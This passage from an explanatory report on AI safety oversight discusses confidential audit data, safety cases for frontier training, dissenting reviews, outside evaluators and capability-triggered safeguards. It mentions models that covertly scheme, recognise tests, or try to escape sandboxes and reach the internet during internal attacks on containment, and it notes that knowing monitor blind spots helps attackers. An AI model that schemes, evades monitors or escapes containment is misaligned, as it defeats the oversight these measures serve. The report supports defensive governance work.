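Publishing all these results would help attackers. If outsiders know which harmful sessions the monitor misses, or that the agent can act for 40 minutes on a Sunday night before anyone responds, they know what to try and when. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers put summaries in their public safety reports and give the full data, in confidence, to an auditor such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company.

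The public report might show that reviewers found 40 of 50 planted defects this quarter, down from 43 last quarter, and that exceptions rose from 60 to 75. The auditor would see which defects the reviewers missed and which exceptions gave access to sensitive systems. An attacker would learn little from the totals, but a reader could see the trend and ask about it.

Summaries can also hide problems, such as the three deaths missing from BP's report to its chief executive. Developers should agree on definitions beforehand, so that none of them can quietly stop counting some exceptions. The auditor also has to be free to say publicly that a summary is misleading, even if the details stay secret. A public institute can do this more easily than an auditing company that hopes to have its contract renewed.

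Carlucci and colleagues point out that current AI rules do not generally require this kind of operational data. A published safety framework describes how controls are supposed to work, but only repeated measurements can show whether they still work that way.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or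 nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documents cover the model's alignment, the sandboxes that contain it and the monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote them writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI said it was already putting these measures into practice.

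The rule closest to Leveson's method is a plan to pause all affected training if a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case. This would work well for a sudden discovery, such as a security flaw in the sandbox. It is less suited to erosion, because somebody has to notice that an assumption has weakened, and a gradual decline may never be noticed. OpenAI could add a list of the case's assumptions with dates for rechecking each one. It already plans a similar check on the model's ability to recognise tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track this ability and block a run if it exceeded a set threshold.

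The Indian Express reports that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Following them would not show whether reviewers were approving a coding agent's changes too quickly once employees had started to use it. In November, OpenAI said it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. These reviews can catch a weak control at those two points, but reviewers, exceptions and workloads can change for months afterwards.

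OpenAI's continuous attacks on its own containment are more useful for detecting erosion. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These attacks test whether a control works now, and they become harder to withstand as the models improve. But OpenAI describes this testing for its research systems, and human reviewers need to be tested separately.

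A developer that writes its own safety case also has reasons to be persuaded by it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of its own. They found substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. OpenAI's dissenting report is meant to counter a developer's bias toward its own case, but its author also works for OpenAI. The report is still better than having nobody try to refute the case, as with the safety work on the Nimrod.

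Writing a safety case for a system already in use can also help. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the researcher Sam Bowman explains how his team examined nine ways a deployed model might cause harm and wrote a couple of pages of argument about each. The team had earlier prepared detailed cases for hypothetical models, but working on a real deployment revealed constraints they had to account for. An argument about actual monitors and access rules also gives later reviewers specific claims to recheck.

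### Outside evaluators and audits

Embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic may have the best chance of seeing controls weaken. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Evaluators could watch ordinary work, as FRAM requires, and notice that people approve exceptions more readily than they did six months earlier. They would need to stay long enough, or see enough old records, to make that comparison. But if they work beside the same colleagues for years, they may come to see their shortcuts as normal too. The companies could reduce this risk by replacing some evaluators each year.

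The White House accord of 29 September looks weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet all three terms by appointing people and writing procedures. An auditor would learn much more by testing reviewers with planted defects than by reading the review policy, but the accord is voluntary, so much depends on what each company asks its auditor to do.

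Illinois's annual audits start in 2028. They can detect erosion if the auditor repeats the same measurements each year, but unless the company has kept older records, the first audit will give only a baseline and the first comparison will come in 2029. Erosion could also go unnoticed between audits. If reviewers' success rate was 80 per cent at one audit and fell by two percentage points each month, it would be 56 per cent by the next. Companies would therefore still need to measure the rate themselves between audits, and the auditor could check their results. Auditors who only confirm that a developer has the documents it promised will repeat the mistake of the inspectors at Moerdijk.

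In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could define a few measures, such as how long an exception has been in place, so that auditors could compare companies. Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI's safety-case plan would be far better than present practice if fully carried out, although he is not sure it would be enough.

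At the start of December, OpenAI's leaders also proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first level, companies would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the requirement.

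In Leveson's terms, each level would be a signpost. When a model reached one, the company would have to re-examine its safeguards, which could reveal a monitor that no longer suits the model. Merging two review teams or letting exceptions accumulate around the same model would not trigger a review. A model could also become considerably more capable without triggering one, because OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.
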